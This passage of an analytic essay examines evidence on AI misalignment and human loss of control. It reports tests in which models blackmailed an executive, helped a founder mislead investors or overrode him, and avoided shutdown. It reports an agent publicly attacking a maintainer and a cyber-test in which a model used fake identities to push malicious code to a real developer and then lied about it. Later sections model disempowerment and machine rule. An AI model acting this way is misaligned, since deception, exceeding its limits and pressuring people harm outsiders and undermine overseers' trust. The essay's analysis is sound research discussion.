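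Anthropic then compared Opus 4's runs by whether the model wrote that its situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it described the situation as real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it described it as a test. One might expect the opposite if the model had been performing for an audience. But the comparison does not rule out role-play, because a model absorbed in a story would also write as though the story were real.

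Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks for new failures in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. The model told 11 investors that $180,000 remained to be shared out, although a lawyer's note said to wait for her approval. It later removed the payment from the records at Marcus's request, and refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest approval. In a second run, GPT-5.5 recognised the figure was misleading and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors after Marcus had told it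 to stop.

In nearly the same situation, one model thus variously helped with wrongdoing, refused on moral grounds, and reported it. It is hard to find a single motive that explains all three. The reporting also matters for predictions that machines would rule benevolently, because the model overrode the person it worked for to protect others. In other scenarios, some models interfered with work that the people in charge of them had approved, usually openly and occasionally in secret.

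Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave about 16 percent of the time (the upper end of their 95 percent interval). They also designed the scenarios to produce failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

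In one reported case outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

### Lessons from talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, see weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers did not intend. They see similar weaknesses in research from the 1970s, when several teams thought they had taught apes to use human language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly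 prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models in language suited to human minds. For example, researchers have told a model both to reach its goal at all costs and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes avoided shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose a more mundane comparison, telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model gave similarly inconsistent responses, the shutdown result would reflect contradictory instructions rather than any particular wish to survive.

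They make a similar complaint about the blackmail scenario, which closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They point out that an actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor would do outside the theatre.

The criticism is fair for much of the 2025 work. It is strongest against claims about how often models would misbehave in ordinary use, because rates from contrived scenarios cannot establish that. It is weaker against the claim that models *can* choose harmful means without being instructed to, which a single clear case can support. The actor comparison also assumes that a model can tell fiction from reality as an actor does, but a model may not do so reliably. If it has internet access, it might treat real people as characters.

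Summerfield and colleagues asked for better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. A year later, their own institute had a case that no researcher had scripted.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that some AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI was testing how well the agents could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions against real targets, which occurred in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's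 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network used software from a project on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The project's developer had nothing to do with the exercise, but Mythos 5 sent them a malicious change and used fake identities to press for its approval. When a reviewer spotted the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. The developer never accepted the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

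Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put more responsibility on the testers, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with models whose safety filters were off. AISI agreed that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but those choices do not explain why the model tried to attack outsiders.

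One explanation is that Mythos 5 mistakenly believed the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, since it had called them "personas" in its reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting this belief would stop the attack. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real, uninvolved person. They then let the model continue in a simulation and, in separate runs, asked it about the developer.

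With about four added pieces of information about harm, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every run with all 16. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. A model that wanted to hurt the developer, or to gain power for its own sake, should have been harder to stop. Its conduct fits better with a strong tendency to finish the task by any route not expressly prohibited, although the three attacks despite a direct prohibition are hard to excuse.

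Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning about whether the developer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. For example, Mythos 5 noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the developer must be an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Ordinary confusion should have produced errors in both directions. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motivation is completing the assigned task, though they admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

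An indifferent machine would not have needed such excuses. Mythos 5 may have given some weight to human welfare but overlooked it under pressure. Or training may have taught it to write acceptable-looking reasons for whatever it was about to do. Anthropic's tests before the incident slightly favour the second explanation. In the model's system card, which describes its tests, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware they were transgressive.

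Incidents like this one are rare by one measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, which found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others of similar severity. The testers had told the models in those four cases that they were in a simulation without internet access, so a mistaken belief is a much better excuse there than in this incident.

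### Did newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. Each scenario started partway through a security exercise, after several failed attempts, and gave a model an opportunity to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
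| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 probably have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or scope as its reason, and it was the only one of the seven models in the replay that never went through with the attack.

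The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, while OpenAI's models attacked more with each version, rising from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to its improvement. AISI cannot rule out that the newer Claude models behaved well because they recognised the test, in which case they might still attack when they don't think they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

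Awareness of being tested can distort results in the other direction too. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, and might have behaved better on the real internet. Its instructions still put outsiders off limits, so the attacks were disobedient even if they were harmless. In the original incident, Mythos 5 used the same excuse, but the person involved was real.

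### What present systems can say about stronger ones

These studies show little sign of the primate-like wish to dominate that Pinker rejects. The clearest endorsement of machine rule came from a model that researchers had retrained on bad examples, and even that model was inconsistent. The evidence for instrumental motives is better. Mythos 5 acquired fake identities and sought influence over a stranger's project because these seemed useful for getting a flag, though nobody had told it to value either. This was a small bid for power by the standards of the power-seeking argument, and it served a goal that people had set.

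The incident is most relevant to restraint. The replay shows why the moral answers that reassured Thorstad are poor evidence. Six of the seven models tested continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the developer was real, the mismatch between their answers and their actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But even one such model is enough to show that a model with good moral judgement in conversation may not act on it during a long task.

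Predictions about a superintelligence based on these systems could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's three models became more prone to attack as they became more capable, while Anthropic's improved within months, so capability does not seem to determine whether behaviour gets better or worse. Developers may also change their training methods several times before anyone builds a superintelligence. If they keep rewarding completed tasks more reliably than they penalise harmful shortcuts, they have reason to expect the same fault in stronger systems, where it would be harder to notice.

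Present systems also cannot show what a machine would do with a good chance of taking control, because none of them has one. A simulated chance would be informative only if the models mistook it for a real one, and newer models are increasingly good at recognising tests.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to increased uncertainty.

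## Losing control when no machine wants it, and whether it could be regained

People could also lose the final say by delegating decisions to machines one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take those decisions back. This scenario assumes almost nothing about machine motives. The machines would not need ambition or a hidden goal, because they would only have to keep doing the work that people gave them.

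### Drifting into dependence

Butler described this route in *Erewhon*. The learned Erewhonian who wants the machines destroyed warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He reckons that people would die out within six weeks if they lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more. Nobody calls a halt, he explains, because people lose nothing by replacing a machine with a better one, but suffer if they neglect machines or make do with inferior ones. A weaver who keeps a hand loom goes out of business, so each manufacturer buys the newer machine, and nobody decides how dependent the whole country should become.

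Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with home-made bombs, gave the argument its best-known modern form in his 1995 manifesto. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a Wired article of April 2000. Joy condemned the killings but admitted he saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski thought people would lose control without handing it over on purpose and without machines seizing it. They would accept more and more machine decisions because these gave better results than human ones. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

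The passage explains why people could not give up the machines, but not why they would want to. A kidney patient can't do without dialysis either, but benefits from it. Dependence would become something worse only if the machines, or the institutions that use them, also stopped serving people.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason why people might lose control even if no machine wants it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A company has to offer wages and bearable conditions to get workers, and a government that ruins its population also damages its army and tax base. People easily overlook how much they gain from being needed, since no large society has ever done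 without human work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

Companies pay people for their work, and people's spending shapes what companies make. If AI does the same work for less, wages fall, and so does ordinary households' share of spending. Production shifts towards whoever still has money, such as governments, automated companies and their owners. Land and electricity might go to data centres instead of homes, even if nobody wanted fewer homes. A manager who insisted on approving every decision would slow the company down, and faster rivals would take its customers.

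So far, people have written, performed and taught nearly all of their culture. This loosely limits how harmful a custom can be, because a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it eventually has nobody left to pass it on. If AI systems produce most stories and news, ideas can spread widely whether or not they benefit people. A chatbot tuned to hold attention could make its users lonelier and still attract more users.

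### A state that can do without its taxpayers

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 90 from people's work and spending and 10 from a mine. Citizens demand a reform that would cost the rulers 20, and threaten a general strike that would stop half of people's work. The strike would cost the government 45, so even rulers who care only about revenue give way. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and 90 units come from a levy on automated companies and 10 from citizens. The same strike costs 5, and the rulers can refuse. The government also has less financial reason to fund schools. A school programme that costs 10 and raises what citizens pay by a fifth brings in 18 in the first case and 2 in the second.

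Automation changes the use of force in a similar way. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers joined the crowds they had been ordered to suppress, and the Tsar fell. Automated police would disobey such an order only if somebody had built them to.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with oil revenue can pay its officials and soldiers without taxing its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them. How it treats them depends largely on what the rulers want. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and get free schooling and health care, but they cannot vote their rulers out. In Equatorial Guinea, oil enriched the president's family while most people stayed poor. The comparison therefore supports a prediction about citizens' power much better than one about their living standards.

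Even the prediction about power has exceptions. Norway was a settled democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Working institutions can evidently survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries, schools and police. No country has yet had a fully automated state, which would not need its citizens for any of that work.

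### How one loss leads to another

Economies, states and cultures also affect one another. Automated companies can pay for lobbying against limits on automation, and a government that fears falling behind a rival has its own reasons to oppose those limits. AI-written media can make the result seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people are losing influence over all three systems at once, they cannot rely on one to correct the others, for example by voting to tax automated companies and share out the proceeds.

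The order in which jobs are automated matters a great deal. If people lose their jobs while officials and soldiers are still human, they are in a strong position and could use it to secure lasting rights. Their position is much weaker if the ministries and the police automate first. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as measuring how much influence people still have and limiting what AI systems may own or decide, would also be far easier to adopt early.

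It isn't obvious that machines rule anybody in this scenario. Wilbin, who interviewed Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud in August 2025, notes that on their account people lose control even if every AI does exactly what it is told. A bank's AI would obey the bank and a ministry's AI the ministry, while competition determined the overall outcome. People would then be disempowered but not yet subordinate. They would become subordinate, possibly without anyone noticing, as AI systems came to take most of their instructions from other AI systems, and once the automated companies, ministries and police would carry on against people's wishes and prevail.

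### Ownership, votes and loyal machines

People who own the automated companies would receive the profits without having to work. Most people own too little to live on such profits, although governments could give everyone a share. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose argument Kulveit and colleagues discuss, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in control. Europe's landed nobility held much of the wealth when industrialisation began, but still lost its dominance to people who ran factories and banks.

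Suppose people own half of all capital, and machine-run trusts hold the other half and reinvest everything. The trusts grow by 10 percent a year. People spend part of their returns, so their holdings grow by 5 percent. After 50 years people own about 9 percent of the total, although they are more than eleven times as rich as at the start. A law against such trusts would prevent this, so how well ownership protects people depends on who makes and enforces the law.

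Votes and laws can outlast the conditions that produced them, but they can also lose their effect. The British monarch still has the legal power to refuse assent to a bill, but none has used it since 1708. Voters might similarly keep all their rights and decide very little. Duvenaud considers a worse outcome, in which democracies are at a disadvantage against governments that restrict civil liberties. According to Wilbin, he expects people who can no longer contribute to the economy to have only activism left as a way to demand a larger share of what AI produces, and millions of unemployed, full-time activists might weaken a democracy. This assumes that states compete closely enough for the difference to matter, and a very rich automated state could probably tolerate a great deal of protest.

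Loyal machines offer more hope, because an AI system aligned with people's interests could warn them where each step was leading and help them plan a way out. But a true warning may not change what any one company should do. If an AI adviser tells a company that automation will eventually weaken everybody, but that refusing to automate will bankrupt it this year, the company will automate. People would need an agreement that bound their competitors too. AI systems could make such agreements easier to negotiate and check that everyone kept to them. This seems to be the best answer to the argument, provided people reach the agreement while they still have something to bargain with.

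Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe each change speeding up the next but leave out resistance. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of very advanced AI as well as from the technology itself, and that major social conflict could redirect or reverse AI's spread.

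Human resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it still has to work through strikes, votes, boycotts or force, and automation weakens each of them. Early resistance could succeed with methods that would fail after mass unemployment. A country that resisted alone would also face rivals that had not resisted.

### What experts make of it

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The loss of human agency, one of the 24 risks, did not rank in the top five for expected severity or for the share of experts who named it among their three greatest concerns.

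Two risks closely related to gradual disempowerment did rank in the top five for severity. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and competition between developers or states about 17 percent. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts thought cost-effective precautions by governments and companies would lower the figure for competition to 7 percent, but the figure for power centralisation only to 11 percent.

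The low ranking of human agency is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short time for a process that could take decades, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their severity scale may suit sudden security disasters better than gradual social change. The rankings also depended on the question asked, since overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument about economies, states and cultures needing people when they discuss why some risks would persist, but their survey did not test it.

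*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the route to permanent disempowerment into three steps that each need their own evidence: people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic means of restoring it. A city that lets an AI system run its buses has taken the first step, but it remains in charge if it can cancel the contract, switch to another supplier or bring back human planners. There is plenty of evidence that people delegate, much less that they lose influence as a result, and almost none yet that they could never get it back.

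### How long would being needed protect people?

People keep some leverage for as long as machines need them. Lo and Zhao, whose model has people restoring AI systems after a shared fault, work out when that need favours cooperation. Five quantities determine the result if restoration is the only help people give:

- *p* is the chance of a shared fault in one generation of AI systems.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping people.
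- *s* is the chance that people restore a helpful system after a fault. They restore a self-serving one with chance 1 − *s*.
- *h*<sub>H</sub> is the number of copies that human restoration adds for each system people choose to restore.
- *h*<sub>A</sub> is the number of copies per system that the machines can restore without people.

If people favour helpful systems at all (*s* above one half), natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

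*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1)

Negative results count as zero, and results above one count as one. The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping people as insurance against faults. The formula subtracts one amount for the restoration that self-serving systems get by mistake, and another for the machines' ability to recover alone. Cooperation persists only if *p*/*c* is greater than the sum of these two amounts. The table shows the share of helpful behaviour when faults occur in 2 percent of generations and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources.

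| Chance that people restore a helpful system | Machines cannot restore themselves | Machines restore a tenth as many copies as people | Machines restore a quarter as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With these numbers, machines would not cooperate even with people who never misjudged a system, once the machines could restore about a fifth as many copies as people could. Machines would still benefit greatly from human help at that point, so cooperation can end long before they stop depending on people.

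Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which autonomy could grow. Machines might put resources into repairing themselves. When this protects them better than spending the same resources on helping people, selection abruptly switches from favoring help to favoring self-repair. Or the number of machines might grow while people's capacity to restore them stayed fixed, so that each machine would get less human help on average. This can end cooperation without any improvement in technology, if the machines can keep multiplying without people.

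In the model, machines that cannot recover at all without people can't drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking population restores fewer machines, and the harm they do shrinks with their numbers. Once machines can recover alone, the outcome depends heavily on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when faults occurred, cooperation reached the level that secured human growth within ten human generations in only 52 percent of runs. Lo and Zhao compare a pair of runs in which people did better in the one with more early faults, because those faults slowed the growth of the machines.

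The model also suggests that people could not rely on good behaviour established while they were in control. Suppose that helping uses 5 percent of a system's resources, that AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation, and that people stop favouring the helpful ones. The ratio of fully helpful systems to self-serving ones would then fall to about 8 percent of its starting value within one human generation.

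Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions and not as forecasts, since nobody knows realistic values for most of the quantities. The model also tracks help and population size, neither of which determines who has the final say. (Whether a ruling machine would keep people for their labour or trade with them is a separate matter.)

### What would make the loss permanent?

Human rulers grow old, lose wars and fail to keep up with social and technological change, so few regimes have lasted more than a few centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove most of these sources of instability. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

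The argument begins with a computer's ability to store the same instructions in many places and correct any copy that differs from the rest. A king, by contrast, cannot pass his exact intentions to his heir. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most of them are corrupted at once is about three in a million. With seven copies it is about one in 29 billion. Copying does not protect against a mistake in the original instructions, because every copy would contain it.

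Machines might still interpret unchanged instructions differently as they learned, much as judges reinterpret an old constitution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system before important decisions, or take a majority vote among systems with different experiences. It could also forbid any line of thought that might change its values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy.

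They claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Their case for its lasting millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. That would be a deliberate act, unlike the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even people who rely on lock-in have doubts about it. One blogger had used the idea to argue that this century could shape the very distant future, but called that discussion "pretty hand-wavy" in the post *Weak point in “most important century”*.

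If people lose control through gradual drift, nobody has planned the result, so the machines might have no single goal to preserve. Automated companies and ministries could keep changing beyond recognition, yet people might still never regain the final say, just as gorillas have not regained control of their forests despite all the changes in human politics.

Outside powers have often ended a country's subjection, as the Allies did in occupied Europe in 1945. If one machine-run institution dominated the world, no outside power could do this. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving to settle in space. But rivalry also pushes companies and states to delegate to machines. A world government could end this rivalry, but if people later lost control of its machines, no outside power could help them.

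Lost skills would slow any attempt to regain control. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before the clinics introduced it. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. People can relearn a skill from books, recordings or the machines themselves, but if they had forgotten how to run their country's power grid, they would still need electricity while they relearned.

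People might also stop wanting the final say. Children who grew up with AI tutors and companions could find human government as strange as most people now find hereditary rule. If machines had deliberately instilled contentment with machine rule, it would not count as people's own. But a culture might also adapt to it slowly without anyone intending it, and no clear line separates that kind of influence from an ordinary upbringing. People brought up to revere kings eventually overthrew some of them after reading books the kings had failed to suppress, but a machine that chose what everyone read could prevent such a revolt without banning books.

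## Would machines in control keep humans alive?

Humans must be alive to be subordinate, so anyone who predicts lasting machine rule over humans has to explain why machines with the final say would keep them alive. The machines might find people useful, decide they are not worth the trouble of removing, or care about them at least a little. If the machines were indifferent, people's survival would depend on how useful they were and how hard they were to remove.

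Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, thinks neither would save them. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he points out that plants and animals contain energy, which a machine would gain by burning them whenever collecting it took less energy than it yielded. Having asteroids available would not change this, because the machine could use both. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth even if the machine never touched it. Finally, people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could be a serious rival to the first.

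### Ruling people for what they produce

Samuel Butler expected machines to look after people because they would need human labour. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, develops a similar hope into an economic model. Thompson grants that the machine is indifferent, acquisitive and likely to become far stronger than people. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own, so it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections in the model one at a time.

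In the mildest case, a government can still punish theft. The machine gains most by stealing and getting away with it, less by buying, and least by stealing and being punished. It will buy if it expects punishment, which it will expect only if people lose less from punishing it than from the theft. If they lose 10 units from a theft and would lose 4 from cutting off the thief's electricity, the threat is credible. If they would lose 15 from cutting it off, they will put up with the theft, and the machine can work that out in advance. People who can punish a machine still have much of the final say, so this case is not yet subordination.

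Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the machine, but that equally strong machines control the neighbouring territories. If the local machine takes everything, people will move their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A machine that cares about future income may therefore take only part each year, which Thompson calls skimming.

Rivalry between machines could also get people killed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, made this point in a reply to Soares. In a war between machines, the side that industrialised a few days faster might win nearly everything, so each side would have a reason to strip the land without regard for the people on it. Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. Thompson's rivals protect people because they compete for subjects,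 but their rivalry would endanger people if they competed for territory instead.

If the machine has no rivals, people cannot leave. For this case Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler takes less from his subjects than a passing bandit does, because he will profit from what they produce later. Suppose the machine can either take 100 units of zinc now, after which people produce nothing worth taking, or take 40 units every year forever, starting now. With a yearly discount factor of δ, the yearly 40 is worth 40/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 100 if δ is above 0.6. If δ is 0.9, it is worth 400, so the machine leaves people enough to go on working, but if δ is 0.5, it is worth only 80, so the machine takes everything at once.

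The general condition for taxing people instead of stripping them is

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

*S* is what the machine gets in the year it takes everything, *s* is what it gets in each later year, and *T* is the yearly tax. Thompson uses the same condition for skimming under competition. He expects a superintelligence to meet this condition, because a machine that can restore itself from backups has most of its existence ahead of it and should be very patient. Such a machine would be a "rational autocrat". It might limit its own powers, for instance by fixing the tax rate, if people who trusted the limit would produce enough extra zinc.

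A short-sighted machine has less reason to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would be quicker to take everything. Thompson warns that training AI systems to be short-sighted could backfire for this reason.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. It will steal any surplus it finds, so people produce only what they need to live. A machine that wants them to produce extra zinc has to pay in advance, an idea Thompson takes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The machine pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as what it would gain by ignoring people. If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 30, the machine pays as long as it values later delivery at least six-tenths as much as immediate delivery.

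A machine with overwhelming force could make people mine zinc for it, even though it could not steal zinc they had not mined yet. Thompson discusses slavery only for the patient ruler, who would give slaves food, health care and education as far as this raised their output. The ruler would therefore have little reason to feed someone too old or ill to work, except perhaps to keep the others calm.

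### When the land is worth more without people

In the taxation example, people stay alive because the machine gets nothing once it has ruined them. But suppose it could remove them and get 50 units a year from the same land and energy with its own equipment. Taking everything would then bring 100 units in the first year and 50 in every later year, while taxation would bring 40 a year. The machine would prefer taxation only if its discount factor were at least 1.2, and a discount factor cannot exceed 1, so it would take everything however patient it was.

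Patience could even lead a machine to replace its human subjects. Suppose that clearing the land and building the equipment to replace them takes 100 units of output now and raises the machine's yearly output from 40 to 50 units starting next year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 10 units a year are worth 90 today, so the machine keeps its subjects. For a more patient machine, with a discount factor of 0.95, the same gain is worth 190, so it replaces them.

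Thompson avoids this result by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*. That is reasonable if *s* is, as Thompson reads it, the output of people who have lost everything and have little reason to work, but not if *s* includes what machines could produce in their place.

Thompson makes two brief replies that bear on replacement. In a footnote, Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its attention would be worth more on interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to them. In the conclusion, Thompson considers a machine that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, as a polluter does, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since the machine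 is assumed to have no use for what they make.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), who co-founded MIRI, explained the principle of comparative advantage and its limits in a Twitter thread that the forum LessWrong reposted. In his example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they do not trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both countries gain even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

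The calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone. It leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by seizing Sylvania's land than by trading. It also assumes that the Sylvanians go on living, whatever they earn.

Even without a hostile ruler, human wages could fall too low to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a machine can do a person's daily work with 1 kilowatt-hour, then, ignoring the cost of the equipment, nobody has a reason to pay the person more than that. The person would earn less energy than their body uses, and growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it. They would still have a comparative advantage in some job, but it would pay too little to keep them alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related case about an ordinary market economy in which AI can replace people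 in every kind of work.

Thompson's point about the machine's valuable attention has some merit while computing is scarce. But mining zinc does not require a superintelligence. The machine could build simple robots to do it, and people would keep the job only if they produced more zinc than the robots did from the same land and energy.

### Horses and dogs

Horses went through something like this in the United States. Farms had 21.4 million of them at the start of 1915, when the decline began, according to *Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a study for the Department of Agriculture, counts mules as well and finds a fall from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. Horses could still plough as well as before, but tractors did the work faster, and one study that Csorba cites found that tractors cut the operating cost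 of some tasks by up to half.

Farmers got rid of their horses gradually. They presumably let many grow old without breeding replacements, but they also sold many for slaughter. From 1948 to 1958, the number killed for animal food at inspected plants equaled about 40 percent of the decline in the horse population. Most of the horses still working did very little, and two-thirds of the farms that used them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days. They lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, whose owners often could not afford a tractor. Human workers might similarly keep working for a time where machines were not yet worth installing.

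Many economists dislike the comparison between humans and horses. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, notes that horses basically had one job, and thinks that getting from "AI can do what humans do" to human obsolescence takes several further, unstated assumptions. People have moved into new kinds of work whenever machines took over old ones. According to Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. This is good evidence about machines that could do some human work, but a superintelligence with its own industry could do the new tasks as well. People also own land and shares, which horses never did, but under machine rule, ownership protects people only as long as the machines respect it.

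Dogs have done much better than horses, and there are hundreds of millions of them. Most pet dogs do no work that would pay for their food, but people keep them because they like dogs. A species can evidently flourish under a stronger one without being economically useful to it.

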